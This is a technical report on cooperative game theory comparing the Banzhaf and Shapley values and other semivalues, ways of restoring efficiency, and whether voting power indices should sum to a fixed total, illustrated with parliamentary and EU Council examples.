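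| Members | Banzhaf total if all must agree | Banzhaf total under simple majority | √(2n/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3125 | 1.875 | 1.784 |
| 15 | 0.0009 | 3.142 | 3.090 |
| 101 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8.039 | 8.019 |
| 1,001 | 9 × 10⁻²⁹⁹ | 25.250 | 25.244 |

Simple majority gives the largest Banzhaf total of any voting rule for an odd number of members. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state this result and interpret the total as the expected number of voters who agree with the outcome minus the expected number who disagree. This interpretation follows from Penrose's observation that a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the chance of being decisive. Under simple majority, the side with more voters always wins, so no other rule can make the difference larger.

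The parliament falls slightly short of this maximum. Parties 1 and 2 together outvote the other three, as do parties 1 and 3. Either side can be the one voting yes, so this happens in four of the 32 ways the five parties can vote. In those four cases the difference is −1, where a majority of equal members would have made it +1. This lowers the average by 2 × 4/32 = 1/4, which takes the total from 15/8 to 13/8. Under unanimity, the outcome is no unless every member votes yes, so agreement and disagreement nearly balance on average.

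The Banzhaf total also has a lower limit in bodies where exactly one of each coalition and its complement wins. Random voting then makes yes and no equally likely, and an inequality in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* implies that the total is at least 1. It equals 1 only in a dictatorship, where a single member decides everything, so in every other body of this kind the Banzhaf value distributes more than the full value.

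*Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) points out that for any fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, the binomial total in voting games is also at most a constant times √n. The constant depends on α, and the total can grow in proportion to n if α changes with n. For example, if all n members must agree and α = 1 − 1/n, the total is about n/e, or 37 for 100 members.

Semivalues that spread the joining probability x over a range do better. In a monotonic game, their total payout is at most v(N) times the highest density of x, the same bound as for games with a continuum of players. With density 6x(1−x), for example, the total never exceeds 1.5 times the full value, and simple majority voting among equal players approaches this limit as the number of players grows. No such limit applies to the Banzhaf value, because it has no bounded density.

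The shortfall is also smaller. If all 101 members must agree, the density 6x(1−x) gives a total of about 0.058, which is a small part of the full value but vastly more than the Banzhaf total.

### Games in which other semivalues distribute the full value

By the projection axiom, every semivalue distributes the full value, v(N), in additive games. This is also true in some other games. A semivalue's total payout is a weighted sum of the rises in average worth from one coalition size to the next, so all semivalues distribute v(N) if and only if those rises are equal.

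Among voting games, only dictatorships qualify. The average worth of a single member must be 1/n, so exactly one member wins alone. Every coalition containing that member then wins. These coalitions make up the required share, s/n, of those with s members, so no others can win.

Outside voting, some games that are not additive meet the condition. Fried describes a pattern of gains and losses among four players that leaves every semivalue unchanged. Suppose A, B, C and D can each earn 10 alone. The pairs AB and CD earn 2 extra by working together, the pairs AC and BD lose 2, and there are no other effects. Each person belongs to one pair that gains 2 and one that loses 2, so every semivalue gives each person 10, and the total is the full value of 40.

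The errors reappear if some of the players leave. A and B alone would earn 22, but the marginal index would give them 12 each, or 24 in total. A semivalue can therefore distribute the full value of a game but not of all its subgames. Carreras and Giménez prove that if a semivalue's multiple differs from 1 for every size above 1, only additive games equal their power games.

A particular semivalue can be efficient on a larger class of games. It distributes the full value in every game whose dividends belong only to coalitions of certain sizes if its multiple is 1 for each of those sizes. If the semivalue comes from a distribution of x, this means

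average of x^(t−1) = 1/t for every size t with dividends.

The condition always holds for t = 1. For pairs, it requires x to average 1/2. The Banzhaf value meets this requirement, which is why it divided the consultants' fees as the Shapley value does. The symmetric beta semivalues and the equal mixture of the dictatorial and marginal indices also meet it. For any size t, if the multiple is 1, each member receives 1/t of the dividend, so a semivalue that is efficient on one of these classes agrees with the Shapley value there.

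Distributing the full value for coalitions of three also requires x² to average 1/3, which gives x a variance of 1/12. The Banzhaf value fails because its x does not vary. Its multiple for these coalitions is 3/4, the lowest that any distribution of x with average 1/2 can give. The equal mixture of the dictatorial and marginal semivalues gives the highest, 3/2.

A binomial semivalue can have a multiple of 1 for at most one coalition size above 1. With α = 1/√3, or about 0.577, the multiple is 1 for coalitions of three but 1.155 for pairs. Other semivalues can have a multiple of 1 for several larger sizes but not for some smaller ones. Carreras and Giménez give a five-player example with p weights 0.6, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.2. The multiple is 1 for coalitions of four and five, but only 0.7 for pairs and 0.9 for coalitions of three.

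### The potential of a semivalue

A potential assigns one number to each game, such that every player's score is the amount by which the number falls when that player leaves. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, introduced the idea for the Shapley value. They proved that if these falls must add up to the full value in every game, there is only one possible potential, and it gives the Shapley value. (It is unique once the game with no players has potential 0.)

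Every consistent semivalue has a potential too, with the formula

P(v) = sum over all nonempty coalitions S of p(s−1) × v(S),

where s is the number of members of S. To check this, suppose player i leaves. A coalition S without i had weight p_n(s−1) in the full game and has weight p_(n−1)(s−1) afterwards. By the consistency condition, the new weight is p_n(s−1) + p_n(s), so the potential falls by p_n(s) × [v(S with i) − v(S)] for each such S. These are the terms of i's score.

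For the two firms, the Shapley and Banzhaf weights are both 1/2, and the potential is (10 + 20 + 50)/2 = 40. If firm A leaves, the potential falls to 20, so A scores 40 − 20 = 20. If firm B leaves, the potential falls to 10, so B scores 40 − 10 = 30.

In a voting game, the Banzhaf potential is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2^(n−1), which is twice the chance that a random vote passes. Pritchard and colleagues use the term "decisiveness index" for a number like this, which describes a whole voting body. In the parliament, 16 coalitions win, so the potential is 16/16 = 1. If party 1 left and the quota stayed at 68 seats, only 234, 235 and 2345 would win, and the potential would be 3/8. Party 1's Banzhaf score is the difference, 1 − 3/8 = 5/8.

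The Shapley value's potential is also the total payout of the semivalue with density −ln x, which gives each member of a coalition T of size t a share 1/t² of T's dividend. In *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, Casajus and Huettner (2017) split each player's Shapley score into a direct contribution, which is the player's payout under this semivalue, and an indirect one, which is what the player adds to the direct contributions of others.

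For the two firms, the direct contributions are 10 + 20/4 = 15 for A and 20 + 20/4 = 25 for B, which add up to the potential of 40. If A left, B's direct contribution would fall from 25 to 20, so A's indirect contribution is 5 and A's Shapley score is 15 + 5 = 20.

### Every semivalue is a Shapley value

In *Potentials in Cooperative TU-Games* (1997), Calvo and Santos studied all the rules that have a potential. *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) credits them and Sánchez (1997) with the theorem that a rule has a potential exactly when its scores in every game are the Shapley values of its own power game. Dragan proved related results for semivalues, and notes in *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues* that Calvo, Santos and Sánchez called the power game an auxiliary game.

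For semivalues the proof takes one step. In the power game, the dividend of T is t × g(t) times the original dividend. The Shapley value divides this dividend equally among the t members, so each receives g(t) times the original dividend, which is also what the semivalue gives them.

In the parliament's Banzhaf power game, for example, party 1 belongs to two pairs with dividend 1, two coalitions of three with dividends 3/4 and −3/4, four coalitions of four with dividend −1/2, and the grand coalition with dividend 5/8. Its Shapley value is

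2/2 + 0 − 4 × (1/2)/4 + (5/8)/5 = 1 − 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8,

which is its Banzhaf score in the original game. Applying the Banzhaf value to the power game would generally give something else. In the three-member council, Dragan finds that it gives each member 5/8 rather than the original 1/2.

The proof for any rule with a potential uses Hart and Mas-Colell's result. A player's score is the drop in the potential when that player leaves. In each subgame, these drops add up to the total payout, which is the worth of the subgame's coalition in the power game. This condition defines the Shapley potential of the power game, and only one function satisfies it, so the rule's potential is that Shapley potential.

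The theorem also shows why the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with a potential. An efficient rule distributes v(S) in the subgame on each coalition S, so its power game is the original game, and its scores must be the original game's Shapley values. Without efficiency, the class of rules with a potential is much wider than the semivalues. Abe and Nakada show that such a rule need not be linear or symmetric.

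An inefficient semivalue therefore misses the full value because of the amounts it assigns to coalitions, not because of how it divides those amounts among their members. Banzhaf and Shapley both split every dividend equally, but Banzhaf first reduces the dividends of coalitions with three or more members, by a larger proportion for larger coalitions. Because the reduction varies with size, multiplying all the scores by a common factor cannot reverse it.

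## Ways to restore efficiency and what each gives up

A group with a fixed sum to divide can start from the Banzhaf value, or any other semivalue, and adjust the scores until they add up to v(N). The Shapley value is the only efficient rule that is linear and symmetric and gives null players nothing, so any other efficient rule lacks at least one of linearity, symmetry and the null-player property.

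Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 4 by working together, players 3, 4 and 5 earn 7 if all three work together, and there are no other gains. This game is 4 times the unanimity game on {1, 2} plus 7 times the unanimity game on {3, 4, 5}, and v(N) is 11. The Banzhaf value distributes the 4 in full but only three quarters of the 7, which leaves 1.75 undistributed. The table shows two ways to correct this when a sixth, null player is added.

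| Rule | Players 1 and 2, each | Players 3, 4 and 5, each | Player 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 2.33 | 0 | 11 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 9.25 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 2.38 | 2.08 | 0 | 11 |
| Banzhaf, gap shared equally | 2.29 | 2.04 | 0.29 | 11 |

### Rescaling the scores

The first method multiplies every score by v(N) divided by the total payout. In voting games, this turns the Banzhaf value into the normalised Banzhaf index. In the example the factor is 11/9.25, or about 1.19. The method preserves symmetry and still gives null players nothing, but it is not linear. If the players rescale the two projects separately and add the results, players 1 and 2 get 2 each and players 3, 4 and 5 get 7/3 each. Players 1 and 2 would therefore prefer to rescale the projects together, and the other three would prefer to rescale them separately.

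The separate accounts give the Shapley payoffs. If a semivalue gives the members of T a positive score in the unanimity game on T, rescaling it divides that game's value equally among them, as the Shapley value does. If the rescaled rule were also linear, it would therefore be the Shapley value in every game.

Rescaling also makes players' payoffs depend on gains they did not contribute to. Suppose player 1 has a private income of 10, which counts towards the worth of every coalition that includes player 1. The Banzhaf scores now add up to 19.25 and v(N) is 21, so the scaling factor falls to 12/11. Players 3, 4 and 5 get 1.91 each instead of 2.08, although their marginal contributions are the same as before. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a player's payoff depends only on that player's own marginal contributions (recalled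 in Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2012, *Axioms of invariance for TU-games*). Any symmetric repair that does not produce the Shapley value therefore has some dependence of this kind.

Rescaling is undefined if the total payout is zero. With a regular semivalue in a monotonic game, this happens only if every coalition is worth 0. But it can also happen in a non-monotonic game. Suppose three people can each earn 2 alone, but any two of them, or all three, earn only 1 together. Each person's Banzhaf score is 0, so no scaling factor can make the scores add up to 1.

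A negative total is worse, because rescaling then reverses the players' ranking. If person A could earn 3 alone instead of 2, the Banzhaf scores would be 1/4 for A and −1/4 for each of the others. These add up to −1/4, so rescaling multiplies each score by −4, giving −1 to A and 1 to each of the others. A would receive the lowest payoff as a result of being able to earn more alone.

Rescaling also removes information about the total. In the earlier committee of three equal members, moving from majority rule to unanimity halves each member's swings but leaves the normalised scores at 1/3 each. Comparing normalised scores across voting rules has caused problems in debates about voting in the European Union.

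### Sharing the gap equally

The second repair adds an equal share of the gap, (v(N) − total payout)/n, to every score. The semivalue and the gap are both linear in the game, so the repaired rule is linear too, and it treats players symmetrically. But null players now receive a share of the gap. In the example, player 6 contributes nothing and receives 1.75/6, or about 0.29. Without player 6, the other five would each get an extra 0.35, so including player 6 lowers each of their scores by about 0.06.

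Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, in *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value*, credit both repairs of the Banzhaf value to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman. One of their examples is a committee of three members who must all agree and a fourth member with no votes. The Banzhaf scores add up to 3/4, so each of the four receives an extra 1/16, and the member with no votes gets 0.0625. (The paper prints 0.1875, which would make the payoffs add up to 1.125.)

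When a semivalue distributes too much, subtracting the excess equally from all players gives null players negative scores. In the Catalan parliament, the Banzhaf total is 5/8 too high. Taking 1/8 from each of the five parties leaves 1/2 for party 1, 1/4 each for parties 2 and 3, and nothing for parties 4 and 5, although both have swings. If a sixth party with no seats joined, each party would lose 5/48 instead, and the new party, a null player, would score −5/48.

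Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also study a version that never gives players less than they could get alone. When no player can get anything alone, as in these parliaments, it takes the same amount from everyone but never lowers a player's value below zero. With six parties, the five old ones would again get 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the sixth would get 0. This version gives up linearity because the limit applies only in some games. Null players can still gain when the original semivalue distributes too little.

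### Least square values

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo give a second justification for sharing the Banzhaf gap equally in *The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus*, without starting from the Banzhaf value. They define a coalition's excess as its worth minus the sum of its members' payoffs, and treat it as a measure of the coalition's dissatisfaction. Among all payoffs that add up to v(N), they choose those with the smallest sum of squared excesses. The solution is the Banzhaf value with its gap shared equally. Geometrically, these payoffs define the additive game closest to the original among those with the same v(N).

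Ruiz and colleagues show that this is the only efficient and linear rule that satisfies projection and a condition on how any two players compare. If one player's contributions to all the coalitions that contain neither of them have a larger sum than the other's, that player must receive at least as much as the other. In the five-player version of the example, four of the coalitions without players 1 and 3 contain player 2, and player 1 adds 4 to each, a sum of 16. Two contain both 4 and 5, and player 3 adds 7 to each, a sum of 14. The condition therefore requires player 1 to receive at least as much as player 3, but the Shapley value gives player 3 more.

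Whether this counts against the Shapley value depends on whether all coalitions should matter equally, as the condition assumes. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, relax this assumption by giving each squared excess a weight m(s) that depends on the coalition's size s. Each choice of weights gives a least square value, and the Shapley value is one of these values.

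Laruelle and Merlin (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, describe the link with semivalues. If the gap of any semivalue is shared equally, the result is the least square value with weights proportional to

m(s) = p(s−1) + p(s) for s from 1 to n−1.

When a coalition of s members contains player i but not player j, its worth counts towards i's score with weight p(s−1), because i could have joined last, and against j's score with weight p(s), because j could join next. The difference between the two scores therefore depends on the weights only through the sums m(s) = p(s−1) + p(s), and equal sharing leaves that difference unchanged.

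With five players, the Banzhaf sums are 1/8 for every coalition size from one to four, while the Shapley sums are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The Shapley value therefore gives coalitions of one or four players three times the weight of coalitions of two or three, which is why it favours player 3, who needs two partners. With three players, both values have sums of 1/2 and 1/2, so sharing the gap equally turns the Banzhaf value into the Shapley value, and null players still get nothing.

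With this repair, the dictatorial index gives each player v(i) plus an equal share of what remains. In the five-player example, everyone gets 2.2, whereas the repaired marginal index gives players 1 and 2 only 0.4 each and the others 3.4 each.

Some least square values are not repairs of any semivalue. With four players and all the weight on pairs, p(0) + p(1) and p(2) + p(3) would both have to be 0 while p(1) + p(2) was positive, which is impossible because the weights p cannot be negative. The same conditions ruled out four-player weights that would produce the three-player weights (0, 1/2, 0) earlier in this report.

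### All linear, symmetric and efficient rules

Malawski (2013), in *"Procedural" values for cooperative games*, uses a formula, due to Ruiz and colleagues, that covers every linear, symmetric and efficient rule. Each rule is defined by numbers b(1), ..., b(n−1), which may be negative, and b(n) = 1. For every coalition T of t members other than the grand coalition, the members receive b(t) × v(T) in equal shares, and the outsiders pay the same total in equal shares. All players also share v(N) equally. The transfers cancel, so the payoffs sum to v(N). If every b(t) below n is 0, everyone gets v(N)/n. The Shapley value has b(t) = 1/C(n,t).

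Béal and colleagues prove that under these rules, no payoff changes if every coalition of one size gains the same amount and v(N) stays the same. This also follows from the transfers, because each player gives as much as they receive. Other semivalues lack this property. For example, raising the quota in a committee whose members have equal votes changes everyone's Banzhaf score.

Malawski studies rules in which players arrive in random order and share what they add with those already there. A player who arrives in position k keeps a fraction of the marginal contribution, fixed for that position, and divides the rest among the earlier arrivals. The result is the Shapley value if everyone keeps everything, and equal division if everyone after the first player keeps nothing. The solidarity value, introduced by Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik in 1994, divides each contribution equally among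 all players present, including the newcomer. For the two firms, which have Shapley values of 20 and 30, the solidarity value gives 22.5 and 27.5.

Since the fractions lie between 0 and 1, no player gets a negative payoff in a monotonic game. The repaired Banzhaf value doesn't fit this scheme. With five players, the second and fifth arrivals would keep half of their contributions, but the third and fourth would keep one and a half times theirs and take the extra half from earlier arrivals, so a null player can end up with a negative payoff.

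*An Axiomatic Approach to Probabilistic Efficient Values for Cooperative Games* (Radzik and Driessen, 2002) keeps linearity, symmetry and the condition on players who add the same amount to every coalition, but has players divide the sum of their expected gains instead of v(N). With Banzhaf probabilities this sum is 9.25 in the example, so the rule is consistent with the players' expectations but leaves 1.75 of the 11 undistributed.

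### Dropping symmetry

A rule that treats players differently can still be linear and efficient and give null players nothing. The main examples are Robert Weber's random-order values, which average each player's marginal contribution over orders of arrival that need not be equally likely. As with the Shapley value, the contributions in each order telescope to v(N). For example, if the five players arrive in numerical order, player 2 gets 4, player 5 gets 7 and the others get nothing.

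The weighted Shapley values are a subset of this family. Each player has a positive weight, and the members of T divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. If player 1 has weight 3 and everyone else has weight 1, players 1 and 2 get 3 and 1, and players 3, 4 and 5 still get 7/3 each. Such weights might suit a partnership in which player 1 represents three people. Random orders give the same payoffs if we choose the last player with probabilities proportional to the weights, then choose the second-last from the remaining players in the same way, and so on.

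Other random-order values do not correspond to any weights. Suppose the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 1/3. In the unanimity game on a pair, the member who arrives later gets everything. B therefore gets twice as much as A in the game on AB, C twice as much as B in the game on BC, and A twice as much as C in the game on AC, a cycle that no fixed weights can produce.

Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, shows that linearity need not be an axiom. Suppose a rule for at least three players is efficient, gives null players nothing, and makes each player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, never falling when they rise. The rule must then be a random-order value, and is therefore linear. With two players, some nonlinear rules also meet these conditions. One gives player 1 the smaller of its two marginal contributions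 and player 2 the larger of its two. For the two firms, this gives 10 and 40, which add up to 50.

### When some coalitions are implausible

The same choice arises for some recent indices that weight coalitions by how plausible they are. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) assigns each coalition a cohesion level, which may reflect ideological distance or a refusal to cooperate. In the Shapley version, the weight on player i joining S is proportional to the usual Shapley weight times a power of the cohesion of S with i. Each player's weights add up to 1. For fixed cohesion levels, the scores are linear and null players get nothing, but the scores generally do not add up to v(N). Pitz and Ferraz treat these scores as the basic measure and rescale them to obtain an index, which is no longer linear. If the total is zero, they set every player's index to 0.

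They apply the index to the German Bundestag elected in February 2025, with 208 seats for the CDU/CSU, 152 for the AfD, 120 for the SPD, 85 for the Greens and 64 for the Left. The winning coalitions are the same as in the Catalan parliament, so the ordinary Shapley scores are the same too, with 2/5 for the largest party. If the other parties refuse to work with the AfD, and all coalitions without it are equally cohesive, the index gives the AfD 0, the CDU/CSU about 0.522 and the SPD about 0.304.

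Before rescaling, however, the formula gives the other four parties their ordinary Shapley scores. Only the AfD's score changes, from 7/30 to 0, which lowers the total to 23/30. The other parties' figures rise only because they are divided by that total. The index therefore shows how the remaining power is shared, but it doesn't show that excluding the AfD gives the CDU/CSU more chances to decide a vote.

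### Rankings survive the repairs

Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, keeps the players in the same order. Stopping scores at zero can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two players. Correcting the total therefore does not settle a disagreement about who should get more. In the five-player example, the Banzhaf value and both of its repairs rank player 1 above player 3, while the Shapley value ranks player 3 above player 1.

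Every regular semivalue ranks players i and j the same way if one of them does at least as well as the other at every coalition size. Freixas (2010), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, calls a game weakly complete if every pair of players can be compared this way. If i leads at one size and j at another, some regular semivalues rank i higher and others rank j higher, because the weights can favour either size.

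In weighted voting games, any two parties can be compared. If party i has at least as many votes as party j, replacing j with i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so no term in the formula for i's score minus j's is negative. A regular semivalue makes every weight m(s) positive, so i scores at least as high as j. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings agree in these games. Lawrence Diffo Lambo and Joël Moulen extended the result in 2002 to all voting games in which any two players are comparable by such replacements, and Carreras and Freixas later extended it to the wider class described above.

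Two-chamber legislatures can fall outside this class. Powers (2017), in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, considers bills that need a simple majority in each chamber. Members of the smaller chamber usually rank higher under every semivalue that gives any of the members power. The exceptions occur when the smaller chamber has an odd number of members and the larger has an even number, at most twice as many. For example, a chamber of five needs three votes, or 60%, while a chamber of eight needs five, or 62.5%. The table gives the swings of one member of each chamber in this example.

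| Joining | Member of the chamber of 5 | Member of the chamber of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 others | 336 | 350 |
| 8 others | 168 | 175 |
| 9 others | 48 | 35 |
| 10 others | 6 | 0 |
| All sizes | 558 | 560 |

The Banzhaf value ranks members of the larger chamber slightly higher, with 560/4096 against 558/4096. The Shapley value ranks members of the smaller chamber higher, with about 0.083 against 0.073, because it gives more weight than the Banzhaf value to each swing in which a member joins nine or ten others. Normalising the Banzhaf scores would not change their order.

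In Powers's model of the US Congress, which includes the president's veto and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, every index ranks the president first and a senator above a representative. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also rank the vice president above a representative, but some other semivalues reverse those two.

Other semivalues can rank players differently even when Shapley and Banzhaf agree. In one of Freixas's examples, a proposal needs any four of players 4 to 8, plus either player 1 or both players 2 and 3. Shapley and Banzhaf both rank player 4 above player 1, but the binomial semivalue with α = 1/4 ranks player 1 higher (0.0146 against 0.0139).

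Outside voting, rankings can differ much more. *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 1999) shows that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings always agree when there are three players but can be opposite when there are more. It also shows that a single 15-player game can have over a trillion strict rankings, depending on the index.

Laruelle and Merlin prove that n − 1 linearly independent least square values can rank the players in any n − 1 ways. This holds even in convex games, where a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Their four-player example is meant to show opposite Shapley and Banzhaf rankings, but the printed worths of the pairs do not produce the reported payoffs. With those worths, both values rank the players 2, 1, 4, 3. Doubling each pair's distance from 700, the average worth of a pair, gives the reported payoffs.

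| Coalitions counted | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single players only | 950 | 940 | 810 | 800 |
| Pairs only | 854 | 833 | 917 | 896 |
| Threes only | 830 | 870 | 880 | 920 |
| Shapley | 878 | 881 | 869 | 872 |
| Banzhaf, gap shared equally | 872 | 869 | 881 | 878 |

The Shapley value is the average of the first three rows, while the repaired Banzhaf value counts the pairs twice. Players 3 and 4 do best in pairs, so the extra weight reverses the whole ranking.

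The differences in this example are small, with every Shapley and Banzhaf payoff within 1% of an equal split of 3,500. Laruelle and Merlin construct their games by slightly changing one in which all players are equal, and they acknowledge that strong disagreements about ranking may require nearly equal payoffs. But the differences can be larger. In the game with two projects, player 3 gets a sixth more than player 1 under the Shapley value and an eighth less under the Banzhaf value.

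## Whether a measure of power should add up to a fixed total

A rule for dividing money has to pay out exactly v(N), but a measure of voting power has to add up to a fixed total only if power is something voters divide among themselves. The usual argument for a fixed total assumes that a voter's power is their expected share of a prize, that the prize is the same size under every voting rule, and that the shares add up to the whole prize.

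### Power as a share of a prize

Some votes fit this description. Suppose the five Catalan parties are about to form a government with 15 ministries. If the Shapley scores are expected shares, party 1 can expect 6 ministries, parties 2 and 3 can expect 3.5 each, and parties 4 and 5 can expect one each, for a total of 15. The Banzhaf scores, read the same way, would add up to more than 24 ministries. Shapley thought of voting bodies in these terms, and Felsenthal and Machover quote his remark that "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

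The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes offer no such prize. As Leech reports, Coleman argued that a vote usually decides whether to take some action, and that the winners cannot divide the action's consequences as they please. If a parliament bans smoking in restaurants, the ban also applies to the parties that voted against it. Coleman also doubted that the prize is always the same size, since one vote may matter far more than the next and there is no common scale for comparing them. The numbers 1 and 0 in a simple game only mark winning and losing, so they don't measure how much a vote matters.

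A fixed prize also makes no sense under voting rules that let two separate coalitions win at once, because they cannot both take the whole prize. The shares add up to the whole prize only if some winning coalition forms. If all five parties had to agree on a government, the talks might fail, so the parties could reasonably expect fewer than 15 ministries in total.

Even when all three premises hold, they lead only to efficiency, not to the Shapley–Shubik index. Napel describes a bargaining model, due to David Baron and John Ferejohn, in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division of the prize. If a winning coalition accepts, the game ends; otherwise, a new proposer is drawn at random. The proposer offers something only to the members of one minimal winning coalition, because that wins while giving away the least. Maria Montero showed that the proposal probabilities can be chosen to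 equal the members' expected shares, and that these shares are then essentially the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

In the Catalan parliament, the nucleolus is 3/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which gives every minimal winning coalition the same total, 5/9. Parties 4 and 5 would expect 1⅔ ministries each instead of one. The nucleolus is efficient, treats players symmetrically and gives null players nothing, so it must violate the transfer axiom. Someone who sees power as a share of a prize therefore still needs a reason to prefer the Shapley–Shubik index. The transfer axiom is a strange requirement for a bargain, because it concerns changes in the list of winning coalitions.

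### Influence and overlapping swings

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, separate two ideas that they think most writers have confused. P-power is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. I-power is a voter's influence on whether a proposal passes. P-power involves bargaining and binding agreements, so it does not apply to a secret ballot, where nobody can check who kept a promise. I-power does apply to secret ballots, because each voter votes on the proposal's merits.

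In their view, P-power is purely relative, while I-power is an absolute quantity, which is the chance that a voter's own vote decides the result. Under Penrose's model of random voting, this chance equals the Banzhaf value. The voters' chances need not add up to 1, because several voters can be decisive in the same vote.

The five parties can vote yes or no in 32 ways. The table gives the number of parties that could have reversed the result alone.

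| Parties that could reverse the result | Ways of voting |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 14 |
| Three | 6 |

At least one party is decisive in 26 of the 32 cases, or 13/16. The Banzhaf total of 13/8 counts 14 of those cases twice and six of them three times, so it is not an amount of influence that anyone has. Adding the values for a smaller group also counts some cases more than once. Parties 2 and 3 each have a swing probability of 3/8, which gives a sum of 3/4, but the chance that at least one of them is decisive is 9/16 because both are decisive in some cases.

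### The Mediterranean bloc

This matters for Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis's 1999 argument that power indices were useless for studying the European Union's Council of Ministers. One of their examples, using figures from Jan-Erik Lane and Reinert Mæland, was a possible bloc of four Mediterranean governments in the 15-member Council. The four governments' normalised Banzhaf indices were 0.112, 0.092, 0.059 and 0.059, which add up to 0.322 (Garrett and Tsebelis printed 0.332). If the four voted as a bloc, its index would be only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power.

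Felsenthal and Machover reply that the absolute figures move the other way. The four separate Banzhaf scores add up to 0.325, while the bloc would score 0.355. Dividing the absolute figures by the normalised ones gives the total for the whole Council, about 1.01 without the merger and about 1.44 with it.

| | Four separate governments | One bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised Banzhaf, the four together | 0.322 | 0.247 |
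| Absolute Banzhaf, the four together | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Absolute Banzhaf, the other 11 together | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Chance that a random vote passes | 0.078 | 0.178 |

The last row follows from the voting weights of the time. A proposal needed 62 of 87 votes, and the four governments had 28 between them. When every government votes at random, a majority that large is rare. If the four always vote together, it becomes much more common, and the other governments are decisive more often. The bloc also gains a veto, because the others have only 59 votes.

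The normalised figures therefore show that the bloc would have less relative influence, accounting for a smaller share of all the swings in the Council than its members did separately. That would be a good reason not to merge if the governments were dividing a fixed prize in these proportions. But the figures do not show that the four would influence fewer decisions, because the total used as the divisor rises by more than 40%.

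Felsenthal and Machover doubt that comparing the bloc's score with the sum of the four governments' scores means anything, since the four swing events overlap. But overlap can only make the chance that at least one of the four is decisive smaller than the sum, 0.325, and the bloc is decisive with probability 0.355. So the bloc would decide more votes than the separate governments do, even counting every vote in which any of them is decisive. It doesn't follow that each of the four would gain, because that depends on how they settle the bloc's position.

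Garrett and Tsebelis also treat forming a bloc and forming a coalition as the same thing. A bloc is a lasting merger that creates a new voting game with fewer voters. A coalition, in the bargaining sense, is a one-time agreement to act together and share the proceeds, and governments may want such an agreement without wanting to merge.

### Postulates for blocs and vetoes

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) argue in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* that a good measure of influence may give a bloc less than the sum of its members' scores. Members of a bloc lose some of their options because they can no longer vote against one another. Extra votes also bring diminishing returns, because a group that already has enough votes gains nothing from another. For example, five equal members under simple majority each have a Banzhaf score of 3/8. If three of them merge, the bloc decides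 everything and scores 1, which is less than the 9/8 its members scored in total before merging.

They also reject the opposite requirement, that a bloc should never score more than the sum of its members' scores, but they accept a modest lower limit, that a bloc should be at least as powerful as its strongest member was alone. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures both meet this limit. A bloc can score more than the sum if its members were mostly decisive when they happened to vote the same way, as the Mediterranean figures illustrate.

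The two measures do worse on five postulates about blockers, voters who can veto any proposal. Abizadeh and Vetta find that the Shapley–Shubik index fails two of these postulates and the Banzhaf value fails four. Under two of the four that the Banzhaf value fails, certain blocs that include blockers must not score more than the sum of their members' scores. For example, if four voters must all agree, each has a Banzhaf score of 1/8. If three of them merge, their total rises from 3/8 to 1/2, although each could already block everything.

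Their own recursive measure passes all five. It credits voters who contribute to a result without being decisive. A random walk starts from a random way of voting and takes voters off the winning side one at a time, choosing at random among those whose removal leaves the result unchanged. The walk stops when everyone left on that side is decisive, and a voter's score is the probability of being among them. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, interpret the measure through these walks and also derive it from axioms.

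The total score is the average number of voters left at the end, which again depends on the voting rule. In a three-member council under simple majority, two voters always remain, so the total is 2 and each member scores 2/3. If all three must agree, three remain when everyone votes yes, which has probability 1/8, and otherwise only one remains. The total is then 5/4, and each member scores 5/12.

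The recursive measure is not a semivalue because it violates the transfer axiom. It gives 5/8 to each member of a pair that must agree, and 5/12 to each member of a trio that must agree. The axiom would then require 2 × 5/8 − 2 × 5/12 = 5/12 for each member of the majority council, but the measure gives 2/3.

### A fixed total without a prize

The Shapley–Shubik index has a better defence than the prize argument. Suppose that a parliament can amend a proposal before passing it, and the possible policies lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high. Each party has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. Under simple majority, the favourite of the weighted median party beats every alternative, because that party and the parties on one side of it always have a majority together. Napel points out that if the favourites are independent draws from the same continuous distribution,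 every order of the parties along the line is equally likely. A party's chance of being the median then equals its Shapley–Shubik index.

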